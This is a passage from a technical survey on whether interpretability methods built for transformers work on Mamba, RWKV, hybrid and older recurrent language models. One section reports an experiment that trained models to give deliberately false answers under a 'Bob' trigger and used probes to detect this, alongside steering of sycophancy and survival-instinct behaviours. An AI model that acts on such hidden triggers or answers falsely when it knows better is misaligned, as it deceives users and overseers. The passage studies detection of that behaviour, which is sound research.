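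The constant-attention model shows that this can happen even within a transformer. Its attention pattern is the same for every input, so plotting it reveals nothing about how the model adds. The addition happens in the MLP. Both of Zhong and colleagues' models place numbers on circles, so they would look very similar under a method that examines only the embeddings.

Pythia's and Mamba's features in the residual stream match closely, but this doesn't show that a method can explain what happens in Mamba's recurrent state.

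A method can also miss a familiar algorithm because the inputs are analyzed in the wrong order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that earlier researchers applied Fourier analysis to transformers trained on modular multiplication and found a mixture of all frequencies with no clear pattern. But multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition when each number is replaced with its discrete logarithm, the power of a fixed base that gives that number. With modulus 7 and base 3, the logarithms of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3. They add up to 5, and $3^5$ leaves a remainder of 5, as does 2 × 6. A network that used the clock algorithm on the logarithms would look disorganized in a Fourier transform taken over the numbers in their usual order.

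Researchers' expectations about transfer depend partly on which methods they have in mind. If the data determine a model's concepts, as Nagaraj and colleagues believe, methods that look for features should transfer well. Circuit analysis written in terms of query and key matrices probably won't transfer directly to a network without them. Barez and colleagues list transferability beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

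### Portable methods for dissimilar networks

Portability doesn't require networks to be similar. If two networks differ, the correct results for them differ too, and a portable method should detect the difference. For example, Zhong and colleagues' two tests are useful because they distinguish networks that use the "clock" algorithm from those that use the "pizza" algorithm. One test measures how much the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs. The other compares the gradients for the two inputs, which are nearly identical in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Both tests need only gradients and output scores, so researchers could run them on a recurrent network as easily as on a transformer.

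Agreement with a transformer is therefore a poor way to validate a method on a new architecture. It would reject a method that correctly reported something new in Mamba, and accept one that found the same features everywhere because they came from the text. Chughtai and colleagues argue that if universality is false, researchers should develop scalable, more automated methods that can directly interpret the models they care about, instead of relying on findings from small models.

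Wu and colleagues checked their explanation of the card-shuffling networks on each network separately. They wrote a program that uses the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a given network, about three times as fast as trying every input. If the explanation is wrong, the proven minimum is still valid but low. They ran the program on 100 accurate networks with the same architecture, and it guaranteed nearly perfect accuracy for roughly half and nothing for the rest.

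Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did depart from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. A guarantee of zero doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, because the proof may be too conservative. The program is also specific to this task and architecture, so a recurrent network would need a new one.

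## State-space and recurrent language models

Mamba and RWKV are language models without softmax attention, so testing interpretability methods on them shows which methods depend on it. Mamba's features closely match those of Pythia, a transformer, in the residual stream, but this is the most transformer-like part of Mamba. The two models differ in how they move information between words, which Mamba does inside its blocks.

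### Inside a Mamba block

A Mamba model is a stack of identical blocks, each doing the work of both attention and an MLP. A block reads the residual-stream vector $x_i$ at position $i$ and adds its output to the stream. Leaving out normalization, biases and a direct path from $c_i$ to the readout, it computes

$$c_i = \mathrm{SiLU}\big(\mathrm{Conv}(W_{\text{in}}x_{i-3},\dots,W_{\text{in}}x_i)\big)$$
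$$h_i = \bar A_i h_{i-1} + \bar B_i c_i, \qquad r_i = C_i h_i$$
$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_{\text{out}}\big(r_i \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g x_i)\big)$$

The first line applies a short convolution that mixes each position with the three before it, then applies SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The second line updates the recurrent state $h_i$ and reads from it. The third multiplies the readout, entry by entry, by a gate that can pass or block each entry.

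The recurrence runs separately for each entry of $c_i$, called a channel, and each channel has its own small state. The current token sets a step size, $\Delta_i = \mathrm{softplus}(S_\Delta c_i)$, which enters two of the three settings in the recurrence:

$$C_i = S_C c_i, \qquad \bar B_i = \Delta_i S_B c_i, \qquad \bar A_i = e^{\Delta_i A}$$

The matrices $S_\Delta$, $S_B$ and $S_C$ are learned, and softplus keeps the step size $\Delta_i$ positive. Because $A$ is negative, a large step erases more of the old state and writes the new token more strongly, while a small step leaves the state almost unchanged.

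### An attention matrix without attention

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that this recurrence can be rewritten as a form of attention. Starting from an empty state, the first two steps are

$$h_1 = \bar B_1 c_1, \qquad h_2 = \bar A_2 \bar B_1 c_1 + \bar B_2 c_2$$

Continuing in this way gives the readout as a weighted sum over all the positions so far:

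$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar A_k\Big) \bar B_j$$

Like an attention weight, $\alpha_{ij}$ measures how much position $j$ contributes to the readout at position $i$. $C_i$ acts like a query and $\bar B_j$ like a key. The product of transition matrices between them has no counterpart in a transformer and depends on every word in between.

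In the earlier example, "The apples in the box", suppose the state is a single number and $A = -1$. Suppose also that "apples" writes with $\bar B = 1$, "box" reads with $C = 1$, and the step sizes are 0.1 at "in", 0.1 at "the" and 0.5 at "box". The weight from "apples" to "box" is then $e^{-0.7} \approx 0.50$. If the step size at "in" were 2 instead of 0.1, the weight would fall to 0.07, because "in" would have erased most of the state. In a transformer, "in" could lower the weight on "apples" only by receiving more attention itself.

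Earlier state-space models also have such a matrix, but its weights are the same for every input. Only models like Mamba, whose parameters depend on the input, have matrices that can show which parts of a particular sentence the model used.

With these matrices, researchers can apply methods that require attention patterns. One of them, attention rollout, estimates how much each input token contributes to the output across all layers. Ali and colleagues' version averages the matrices over channels, adds the identity matrix to account for the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

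$$\rho = \prod_{\lambda} \Big(I + \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \alpha^{\lambda,d}\Big)$$

Here $\lambda$ indexes layers and $d$ indexes the $D$ channels. Averaging can hide a token's influence, because Mamba's weights don't pass through a softmax and can be negative. If "apples" has a weight of 0.5 in one channel and −0.5 in another, the average is zero. Ali and colleagues also report that Mamba's matrices look similar to a transformer's, but they plotted absolute values, which removes the signs.

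There are also far too many matrices to inspect. One small vision model has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three heads. A Mamba language model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers of 1,024 channels, according to *LaTIM* (2025), so a single text produces about 49,000 matrices. Mamba-2 has fewer, but according to *LaTIM*, it is unclear how to combine them into one plot for a layer.

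### The parts outside the recurrence

The matrix $\alpha$ covers only the recurrence. If the convolution copies "apples" one position forward, so that the plural signal enters the state at "in", a map of $\alpha$ would attribute that signal to "in" rather than to "apples".

Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, therefore included the rest of the block. For each channel they write

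$$H = G\,\alpha\,Z\,M$$

$M$ is the convolution written as a matrix, $Z$ holds the scaling that SiLU applies after the convolution, and $G$ holds the gate values. The same approach works for the recurrent models RWKV and Griffin.

To compare the two matrices, they used each to rank a photograph's pixels by relevance to a vision model's answer, then erased pixels in that order. Accuracy should fall quickly if the most relevant pixels go first and slowly if the least relevant go first. The scores below summarize accuracy with 10% to 90% of the pixels erased.

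| Attribution based on | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba's recurrence alone | 16.6 | 39.6 |
| Mamba's whole block | 11.4 | 51.3 |
| A vision transformer's attention | 15.4 | 48.1 |

The fair comparison is between the first two rows, because both are for explanations of the same model. Ali and colleagues point out that such scores don't show that one model is more explainable than another, because erasing pixels can disrupt some models more than others.

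In a separate test, Wolf and colleagues used the maps to outline the main object in a photograph. The overlap with the true outline was 62.5% for the whole block and 53.2% for the recurrence alone. Leaving out only the convolution reduced the overlap to 50.6%, while leaving out only SiLU's scaling hardly changed it.

Even the fuller matrix treats the gates and step sizes as fixed. It can show that the model used "apples" when processing "box", but not why "in" left the state unchanged. Similarly, attribution graphs don't explain a transformer's attention patterns when they freeze them.

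### Steering, lenses and probes

Methods that use only the residual stream don't need an attention matrix. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tested three of these methods, with few or no changes, in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (2025), the published version of their 2024 paper.

The first was steering. They fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same dataset, to follow chat instructions. For each of seven behaviours, including hallucination, sycophancy and a survival instinct, they used pairs of multiple-choice answers, one showing the behaviour and one its opposite. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations at the answer letter for the two kinds of answer.

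Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination), so the two figures are only loosely comparable. It worked best in the middle layers of both models. Steering had almost no effect on sycophancy in either model, so weak steering isn't always due to the architecture.

Steering also had a smaller effect on RWKV-v5 7B than on Llama 2 7B, a transformer of similar size, but the effect was more consistent. Increasing the steering strength in Llama 2 sometimes reversed the effect. These two models are less closely matched than Mamba and BTLM.

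The tuned lens worked much as it does on transformers. In Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and in RWKV-v4 3B, its predictions improved steadily with depth and were better than the logit lens's at every layer.

The third method is for models that give false answers despite having the information to identify them as false. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and incorrectly when it contained "Bob". They made eleven versions with different tasks. They trained linear probes to predict the right answer on easy questions with "Alice", then tested the probes on hard questions with "Bob".

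The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5. A contrast pair presents the same question with opposite answers.

| Probe | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels | 0.71 | 0.70 |

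The probes did slightly better on Mamba than on BTLM in most cases, so Mamba's residual stream contains the information they use. A detector for flagging the "Bob" prompts as unusual did slightly worse on Mamba, with an AUROC of 0.76–0.82 versus 0.81–0.85 on BTLM. Both results come from one pair of models with a simple, artificial trigger for false answers. Deception that arises in other ways may be harder to detect.

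### Steering through the recurrent state

A recurrent model offers a second place to steer. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference of averages for the recurrent state $s_\ell$ at layer $\ell$:

$$\overrightarrow{\mathrm{state}}_\ell = \mathbb{E}[s_\ell \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[s_\ell \mid \text{opposite behaviour}]$$

Mamba's compressed state consists of the recent inputs stored by the convolution and the state of the recurrence. The researchers had expected this compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer than transformers. Steering through the state worked in both Mamba and RWKV. Combining it with ordinary steering through the residual stream usually had a slightly larger effect than ordinary steering alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects.

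They suggest that the two overlap because steering the residual stream already changes the state. This is plausible because each block computes what it writes to the state from the stream, but they didn't measure how much the state changed.

They also steered the state only once, just before the model began its response, whereas ordinary steering adds a vector at every position. When asked for a story about dogs, RWKV then wrote one in French. A single change to a state can fade quickly. If it keeps 90% of its strength at each token, only 12% is left after 20 tokens. Either some parts of RWKV's state last much longer than this, or a few French words were enough to keep the model writing in French. The published examples don't show which explanation is right.

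### How Mamba continues a repeated sequence

Paulo and colleagues did not study circuits. Wang and colleagues matched Pythia's features with Mamba's and also looked for Mamba's version of the induction circuit, which predicts, for example, "Quill" after "Ada Quill met Ada".

One study applied path patching to Mamba-130M. This method replaces an activation but lets the change reach the output only along chosen routes. The study ran the model on random sequences that ended by repeating their first token, with 8 to 128 tokens between the two occurrences, and on versions with a different second token. In a sequence like "Ada Stone met Ada", for example, the right next token is "Stone", and the second version would have another name in its place. The study then replaced single activations in the first run with those from the second and measured how far the score for the right token fell.

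Replacing the recurrent state just before the second "Ada" had by far the largest effect when done in layer 17 of the 24 layers. Layer 20 had the second-largest effect in most cases, with a drop of 0.7 to 2.0. The next experiments traced how the information got into layer 17's state. The table uses the names from the example.

| What they replaced in layer 17 | Average drop in the score for "Quill" |
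|---|---|
| State just before the second "Ada" | 8.1 to 10.2 |
| Convolution's output at "Quill" | about 0 |
| Convolution's output at "met" | 9.1 to 16.8 |
| Convolution's input at "Quill" | 9.1 to 15.2 |
| Convolution's input at the first "Ada" | 8.3 to 11.4 |

For the last row, they changed the first "Ada" instead of "Quill". Both names matter at the convolution's input, but their combined information appears in its output at "met", one token after "Quill". Wang and colleagues call this "off by one".

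The block could write the pair to the state without this delay, since the convolution's window at "Quill" already contains both "Ada" and "Quill". Wang and colleagues don't know why the delay occurs. They saw it again in the indirect-object task, where the model has to name the recipient of a present. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had found a similar shift in a larger Mamba model, so it is unlikely to be specific to one network.

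Step by step, the two circuits compare as follows:

| Step | Transformer | Mamba-130M |
|---|---|---|
| Join "Ada" and "Quill" | An attention head in an earlier layer copies "Ada" to the position of "Quill" | The convolution in layer 17 mixes both names at "met" |
| Store the pair | In the vectors at "Quill", separate from other words | In layer 17's state, together with everything else it holds |
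| Find it again | The second "Ada" sends a query to every earlier position | The second "Ada" determines what the layer reads from the state |
| Predict "Quill" | The induction head writes to the residual stream | The block writes its gated readout to the residual stream |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models implement the same algorithm. This fairly describes the main steps, though they compared the circuits only by eye. The parts are arranged differently because layer 17 joins, stores and retrieves the pair in a single block. Olsson and colleagues' one-layer transformers could do something similar once each key included part of the previous token's key.

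The delay can also mislead a researcher who applies a transformer procedure unchanged. If they expected the record to be at "Quill" and patched only the convolution's output there, they would find no effect and might conclude that layer 17 has no role in induction. A map of the recurrence alone would likewise point to "met". The patch is correct in each case, but the researcher has to know that the convolution moves information before the state stores it.

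### Names and facts

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso chose a Mamba model with 370 million parameters because it was the smallest to do well on the indirect-object task, with about 96% accuracy. Besides patching by hand, they used edge attribution patching, an automatic search that applies the gradient estimates of attribution patching to the connections between components, and adapted it to track token positions. They describe their results as initial evidence that circuit methods work well on Mamba. McCann found that gradient estimates can be badly wrong even in a transformer, Pythia-70m, so the connections the search selects still need to be checked with real patches.

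Factual recall is a harder test because the information comes from the model's weights rather than the prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) used activation patching to find where Mamba recalls facts. In the middle layers, patches had strong effects at the last token of the subject, such as "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". In later layers, the effects were strongest at the last token of the prompt. Researchers had found the same pattern in transformers.

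They also changed facts by rank-one editing, which makes a small change to one weight matrix. Suppose $k$ is the vector that enters matrix $W$ for a certain subject, and $v^*$ is the output that would produce the new fact. The simplest such edit is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. For example, if $W$ leaves all vectors unchanged, and $k = (1, 0)$ and $v^* = (0, 1)$, then $W'$ turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ and leaves $(0, 1)$ unchanged. An input that overlaps with $k$, such as $(0.6, 0.8)$, becomes $(0, 1.4)$, so an edit can also affect related subjects.

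To change a fact that a transformer recalls, researchers usually edit a matrix in an MLP. Mamba's blocks have no separate MLP, so the edit has to target a different matrix. Sharma and colleagues found that such edits can insert facts at specific locations in Mamba. A successful edit shows that changing the matrix can change the model's answer, but it does not show that the model stores the fact there.

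Sharma and colleagues also adapted attention knockout, which blocks information from passing between two chosen tokens. In a transformer, researchers can do this by setting one attention weight to zero. Mamba passes information through a shared state, so they had to change the procedure. They compared Mamba with a transformer of similar size and concluded that the two have many similarities in factual recall.

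### Activation bottlenecks

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to use interpretability to improve Mamba's performance. They looked for bottlenecks, where too much information passes through too few of a model's parts. They decomposed each layer's parameters into simpler pieces and measured how varied the use of those pieces was. In Mamba-130M, this measure peaked at layer 20, which they identified as a bottleneck.

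Within that layer, they summed the states at different tokens, weighted by Ali and colleagues' implicit attention. They then selected the 668 of the sum's 768 dimensions that varied most with the input. To steer the model, they multiplied 435 of these by five and another 155 by two, based on how much worse the model's predictions became when each was set to zero. They tuned these choices once per model on general text, not on the benchmarks.

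The abstract reports an average gain of 8.27% across five state-space models and six benchmarks, but the main text gives the same average for seven models. If the gain is real, it is a rare case of interpretability improving a recurrent model without retraining, but there are several reasons for caution in the paper's numbers.

The text gives Mamba's average improvement as 23.32% and its largest as 17.5%, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. An average can't exceed its largest component, so the two figures can't be on the same scale. In a separate table, Mamba's IFEval accuracy is 72.5% both without steering and with steering at layer 20. Some benchmark scores are also surprising. For example, the unsteered 130-million-parameter model gets 100% accuracy on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, with the inputs cut to 256 tokens.

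The choice of target does seem to matter. In the same table, steering other layers reduced accuracy to 59–69%, and steering random dimensions of layer 20 reduced it to 67%. But the chosen intervention amplifies more than three-quarters of the layer's dimensions, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow bottleneck.

Mohan and colleagues also trained a modified model, Stable-Mamba, to test their diagnosis. At 130 million parameters, it averaged 81.7% on the long-context benchmark RULER, compared with 72.6% for Mamba. However, Stable-Mamba combines seven changes, including the addition of sparse attention. They didn't test these changes separately, so the improvement may have little to do with the bottleneck.

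### What had to change

The methods that needed no changes read from or wrote to the residual stream. Methods that trace information between tokens had to be applied at different places in the model, because Mamba moves that information through its convolution and recurrent state.

| Procedure | Change needed for Mamba |
|---|---|
| Steering through the residual stream | None |
| Tuned lens | None, apart from training a new lens |
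| Linear probes | None |
| Steering through the state | New site: the stored inputs of the convolution and the recurrent state |
| Path patching | New sites: the convolution's input and output, and the recurrent state |
| Rank-one editing | New site: a matrix in the Mamba block instead of an MLP |
| Attention knockout | A new way to block information between tokens |
| Attention maps and rollout | A matrix computed from the recurrence, preferably with the convolution and gate |

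The most detailed evidence comes from the smallest models. The induction circuit comes from a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, and the indirect-object circuit from one with 370 million. Paulo and colleagues tested Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and RWKV models with up to 7 billion. The hybrid Kimi K3 has a thousand times as many parameters as the largest of these Mamba models.

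## Models that mix attention with recurrence

In a hybrid model, information about an earlier word can reach a later one through attention layers, which look it up in the key-value cache, or through recurrent layers, which carry a compressed record of it in their state. An attention map shows only the first route, so it leaves out most of the computation in a model with few attention layers, such as Granite 4.0. The routes also interact, because attention layers compute their queries, keys and values from a residual stream that the recurrent layers have written to. A researcher could therefore analyse each kind of layer correctly and still misjudge their combined effect.

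Hybrid models come in two designs. Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 are sequential, with either attention or recurrence in each layer. Falcon-H1 is parallel, running attention and Mamba-2 side by side in every layer and adding their outputs.

### Attention and retrieval

Early work on hybrids credited attention with retrieval, the ability to find a specific item in the prompt. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) describes two kinds of head that models use to answer multiple-choice questions. A gather head condenses each option into the vector at the option's last token. In a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to the correct option's vector, which lets the model output that option's letter.

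Both kinds appeared in a transformer and in two Mamba-based models, though the Mamba-based models needed more of them and their patterns were blurrier. In a pruned Llama 3.1 8B, disabling one head cut accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU from 66% to 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads in the hybrid model Zamba2-7B from aggregating by zeroing only the last row of their attention matrices. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on knowledge tests stayed at 70%. They also trained Mamba-2 layers to imitate the layers of Llama 3.1 8B one by one, and the assembled copy scored 33% on MMLU. Restoring Llama's original layer 17 raised the score to 50%, and restoring just one head from that layer instead raised it to 44%.

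In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) zeroed every attention head in two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini 1.6. None of the models could then find a sentence hidden in a longer text, but keeping about 15% of the heads was enough for nearly perfect retrieval. The paper concludes that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval, but the experiment shows only that attention is necessary. Removing attention would also break retrieval if it needed both kinds of layer.

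A method developed on transformers can also be less sensitive to recurrent layers. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) studied function vectors, which are a head's average output over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming capitals. Adding such a vector while a model processes a prompt without examples can make it perform the task. They treated state-space heads like attention heads and found that the effective vectors in two hybrids came mainly from attention. However, the method also had little effect on a pure Mamba-2 model, which can learn from examples without attention. The state-space heads in the hybrids may therefore do more than the method detects.

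### Removing one kind of layer

Ablation seems to give the opposite result when the measure is general text prediction. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed all the attention or all the recurrence from two small hybrids. The table gives the factor by which perplexity rose on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Without recurrence | Without attention |
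|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 35,200 | 82 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 53 | 3.2 |

Borobia and colleagues point out that the two rows aren't comparable, because the models were ablated differently. In Qwen they skipped whole layers, including the MLPs. In Falcon they zeroed one of the two parallel paths and kept the MLPs. Qwen also has 18 recurrent layers and only 6 attention layers, so the Qwen ablation in the first column removes three times as much of the model as the one in the second.

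To correct for the number of layers, they removed five random sets of six layers from Qwen. Removing the six attention layers gave a perplexity of 625, which was worse than the average of 350 for four of the random sets. The fifth set included the model's first layer and reached 204,370. Including it raises the random average to 41,154, which makes attention look unusually dispensable.

The first layer's importance is weak evidence that it serves as memory. Zeng and colleagues replaced the first three recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-9B with a linear map that processes each token separately. The model still retrieved perfectly, and its perplexity rose from 10.6 to 44.7, compared with about 60,000 when they removed those layers. The map moves no information between tokens, so lost context can't explain most of the damage from removing the layers.

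### The Encode and Address blocks

Zeng and colleagues used their dictionary prompts ("mango=wood" and seven other entries) to study what recurrent layers contribute when retrieval works. They cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each layer in turn and found that retrieval stayed at chance until they included attention layer 19 (counting from 0), which they call the reader. They then tested each block of consecutive recurrent layers by ablation and by activation patching.

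| Block in Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy after removing it | Answers redirected by patching it |
|---|---|---|
| Encode (layers 0–2) | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Address (layers 16–18) | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Ablation alone would have been misleading here, because the block that the model can't do without is different from the one that determines which entry it retrieves. Removing the Address block also caused a large change inside the model that accuracy didn't reflect, halving the gap between the scores for the right value and a wrong one from 23.8 to 11.6. The reader's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and attention layers 23 and 27 recovered the answer instead. Smaller models had no such backup, and the same ablation reduced accuracy to 0.13 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to 0.00 in a 1-billion-parameter Granite 4.0. Patching was consistent in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen, redirecting 97–99% of answers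 across three prompt formats.

The Address block works by shaping the reader's query. Suppose the dictionary has two entries, and the reader's keys are (1, 0) for "banana" and (0, 1) for "ginger". A query of (0, 3) gives scores of 0 and 3, so softmax puts 95% of the attention on "ginger". If a patch changes the query to (3, 0), the attention moves to "banana", although the keys haven't changed.

To check this in the real model, Zeng and colleagues recomputed the reader's attention with either its query or its keys taken from a run without the Address block. The right entry still received the most attention in every prompt with the altered keys, but in only about half of the prompts with the altered query.

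The block gets the information from its recurrent state. Zeng and colleagues ran two prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the state of the Address layers from the first run to the second, and then ran the second prompt's own last token. The model answered the first prompt's question 99% of the time. Copying the block's input at the last token instead had no effect.

### Moving a block between models

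Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 are independently trained models with different kinds of recurrent layer. Zeng and colleagues replaced one model's Address block with the other's. They left both models' weights unchanged and fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' activations. As a control, they inserted the same block with its recurrent outputs set to zero.

| Donor and receiver | Accuracy with block removed | With control | With donor's block |
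|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B to Granite 4.0 1B | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite 4.0 1B to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B to Granite 4.0 7B | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite 4.0 7B to Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The low control scores suggest that the fitted maps and the MLPs weren't responsible for the results. The last transfer mostly failed. In that setup, the intact Qwen scored 0.75 because Zeng and colleagues cut it off after the reader. The larger Granite splits the task across two Address blocks with an attention layer between them, which they had to leave out.

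This transplant is stronger evidence that the models share a computation than matching features would be, because the receiving model uses the donor's block. But the test covers only one artificial task, and a donor block that works for passing on which key a question names may not work for anything else.

### Keeping the cache or the state

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026) separates the two routes without removing any layers. Its first method, split-prefill, divides a prompt into a context and a query. The model processes the context, which fills the key-value cache and the recurrent state. The researchers then erase either the cache or the state, and the model processes the query normally.

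The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-4B. In the last two tasks, the context included an instruction to answer in a certain language or to speak as a character, such as a pirate.

| Task | Both kept | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a dictionary | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Name the item at a position in a list | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Answer in the requested language | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
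| Speak as the character | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

Falcon-H1-3B showed the same split. With only the cache, it found 64% of dictionary values but used the requested language 1% of the time. With only the state, it found none of the values but used the requested language 79% of the time.

The cache contains the language instruction. When Afendulev and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B, with only the cache, which language it was supposed to use, it gave the language's English name 90% of the time. It rarely followed the instruction, though, naming the language in the language itself only 5% of the time.

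The state seems to preserve the gist of a list better than its exact items. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-4B a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", then asked whether the list had contained "sleep", which it hadn't. With only the state, the model wrongly said yes to 87% of such related words and 10% of unrelated ones. With only the cache, it wrongly said yes to none of either.

Afendulev and colleagues caution that erasing one store creates a combination the model never encounters in normal use, because the model updates both stores at every token. Some of the lost performance may come from this mismatch rather than from missing information. Their second method, state-swap, reduces the problem by combining the cache from one real context with the state from another. If the cache comes from a context that says "mango=wood" and asks for French, and the state comes from one that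 says "mango=steel" and asks for German, the model should answer "wood" in a German sentence.

Both smaller Qwen models followed this pattern in every case, and Falcon-H1-3B did in 99%. A cache and a state from different contexts don't normally occur together, but a malfunction is unlikely to explain such regular results. The division was less clean in Falcon-H1-34B, which got both parts right only about 72% of the time. With split-prefill, that model also kept its character better with the cache than with the state.

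### What the state contributes to retrieval

According to Zeng and colleagues, the recurrent state determines which entry a model retrieves. In the split-prefill experiments, models that lost the state still retrieved well. These findings are compatible because the researchers intervened at different times. Afendulev and colleagues erased the state after the dictionary but before the question. The model then read the question normally, so its recurrent layers could record "mango" in a new state. Zeng and colleagues copied the state when it already contained the question.

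Most likely, the cache carries the dictionary forward from the context, while the state helps form the query that searches it. Erasing the state after the question would test this directly. If so, the reader should then fail to find the right entry, although later attention layers might still recover it.

Keeping only the cache also doesn't isolate attention from recurrence, because the recurrent layers helped produce the cached keys and values while the model processed the context. Split-prefill removes only what the recurrent state would have carried forward.

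*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) found a similar division of labour on questions that need two lookups. A prompt might say that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then ask where the ball is. The model must identify "Alice" before it can search for a place. In four sequential hybrids, recurrent layers carried this intermediate key to an attention layer, which used it to find the answer. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of the rise in the answer's score, although only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens are attention layers.

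They also found some retrieval from the state itself. In seven hybrids, they replaced the states of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with those from a prompt in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of the models, this multiplied the odds of Bob's original place, relative to Alice's, by 1.3 to 2.7. The effect was too small to change the top answer in ordinary runs. For example, multiplying odds of 1 to 20 by 2.7 raises them to only about 1 to 7.

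The claim that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval is too strong, but how much they contribute varies between models. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 showed the effect, but the 12-billion-parameter model it was derived from did not. Qwen3.5 can't retrieve by this route because its last layer is an attention layer.

### Adapting old procedures and inventing new ones

Ablation and activation patching carried over to hybrids, but researchers had to choose new sites for them. In Qwen3.5-9B, patching any single layer of the Address block redirected no answers, while patching all three together redirected 99%. A researcher who patched one layer at a time, as is common in transformers, would have missed the block. The right unit to patch also depends on model size. In Qwen3.5-27B, no single block could redirect the answer, but patching five together redirected 98%.

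Split-prefill and state-swap are new procedures that make sense only for models with two separate stores of context. They also depend on software written for ordinary text generation. Afendulev and colleagues found that many public implementations use a restored recurrent state only when they process one token at a time. If the query arrives as a block of several tokens, the software silently ignores the state and starts from zero. The model then behaves as if it had seen no context, which looks like evidence that the state carries no information.

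Standard controls can miss this error because, when the cache and the state come from the same context, the cache alone may be enough for a normal answer. Afendulev and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the model's output scores under the restored state with those under a state of zeros before recording any results. In one model the difference was exactly zero, but it was 12.1 after they fed in the query token by token.

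## Older recurrent networks, planning agents and looped transformers

Classic recurrent networks have no counterpart to Mamba's attention-like matrix, because their state update is nonlinear. Researchers can also learn little about how such a network works from a single activation, since its algorithm consists of how each state leads to the next.

In 1991, Jeffrey Elman traced how a recurrent network's state changed as it processed a sentence, and others soon extracted finite-state automata (diagrams of states and the transitions between them) from trained networks, according to Barez and colleagues. A 2015 study of character-level LSTMs by Andrej Karpathy and colleagues found the neurons mentioned earlier that tracked quotations or line length. Such neurons show what the network remembers, but not how it keeps or changes the memory.

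### Fixed points

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, treated a recurrent network as a physical system that moves and comes to rest. Suppose the input stays constant and the network updates its state by $h_t = f(h_{t-1})$. A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the update leaves unchanged. Close to it, the update is approximately linear:

$$f(h^* + \delta) \approx h^* + f'(h^*)\,\delta$$

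If the slope $f'(h^*)$ is between −1 and 1, a small disturbance $\delta$ shrinks at every step and the network returns to the fixed point, so the fixed point can serve as a memory. If the slope is larger than 1, the disturbance grows and the network moves away.

Take a network whose state is a single number and which has to remember whether a subject is plural:

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The input $x_t$ is 3 for a plural subject, −3 for a singular one and 0 for every other word. With zero input, the fixed points are −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The slope at a fixed point is $2(1 - h^{*2})$, which is 0.17 at ±0.96 and 2 at 0. In one step, a disturbance of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.02 near 0.96 but grows to about 0.2 near 0. The fixed point at −0.96 is the memory "singular", the one at 0.96 is the memory "plural", and 0 is the boundary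 between them.

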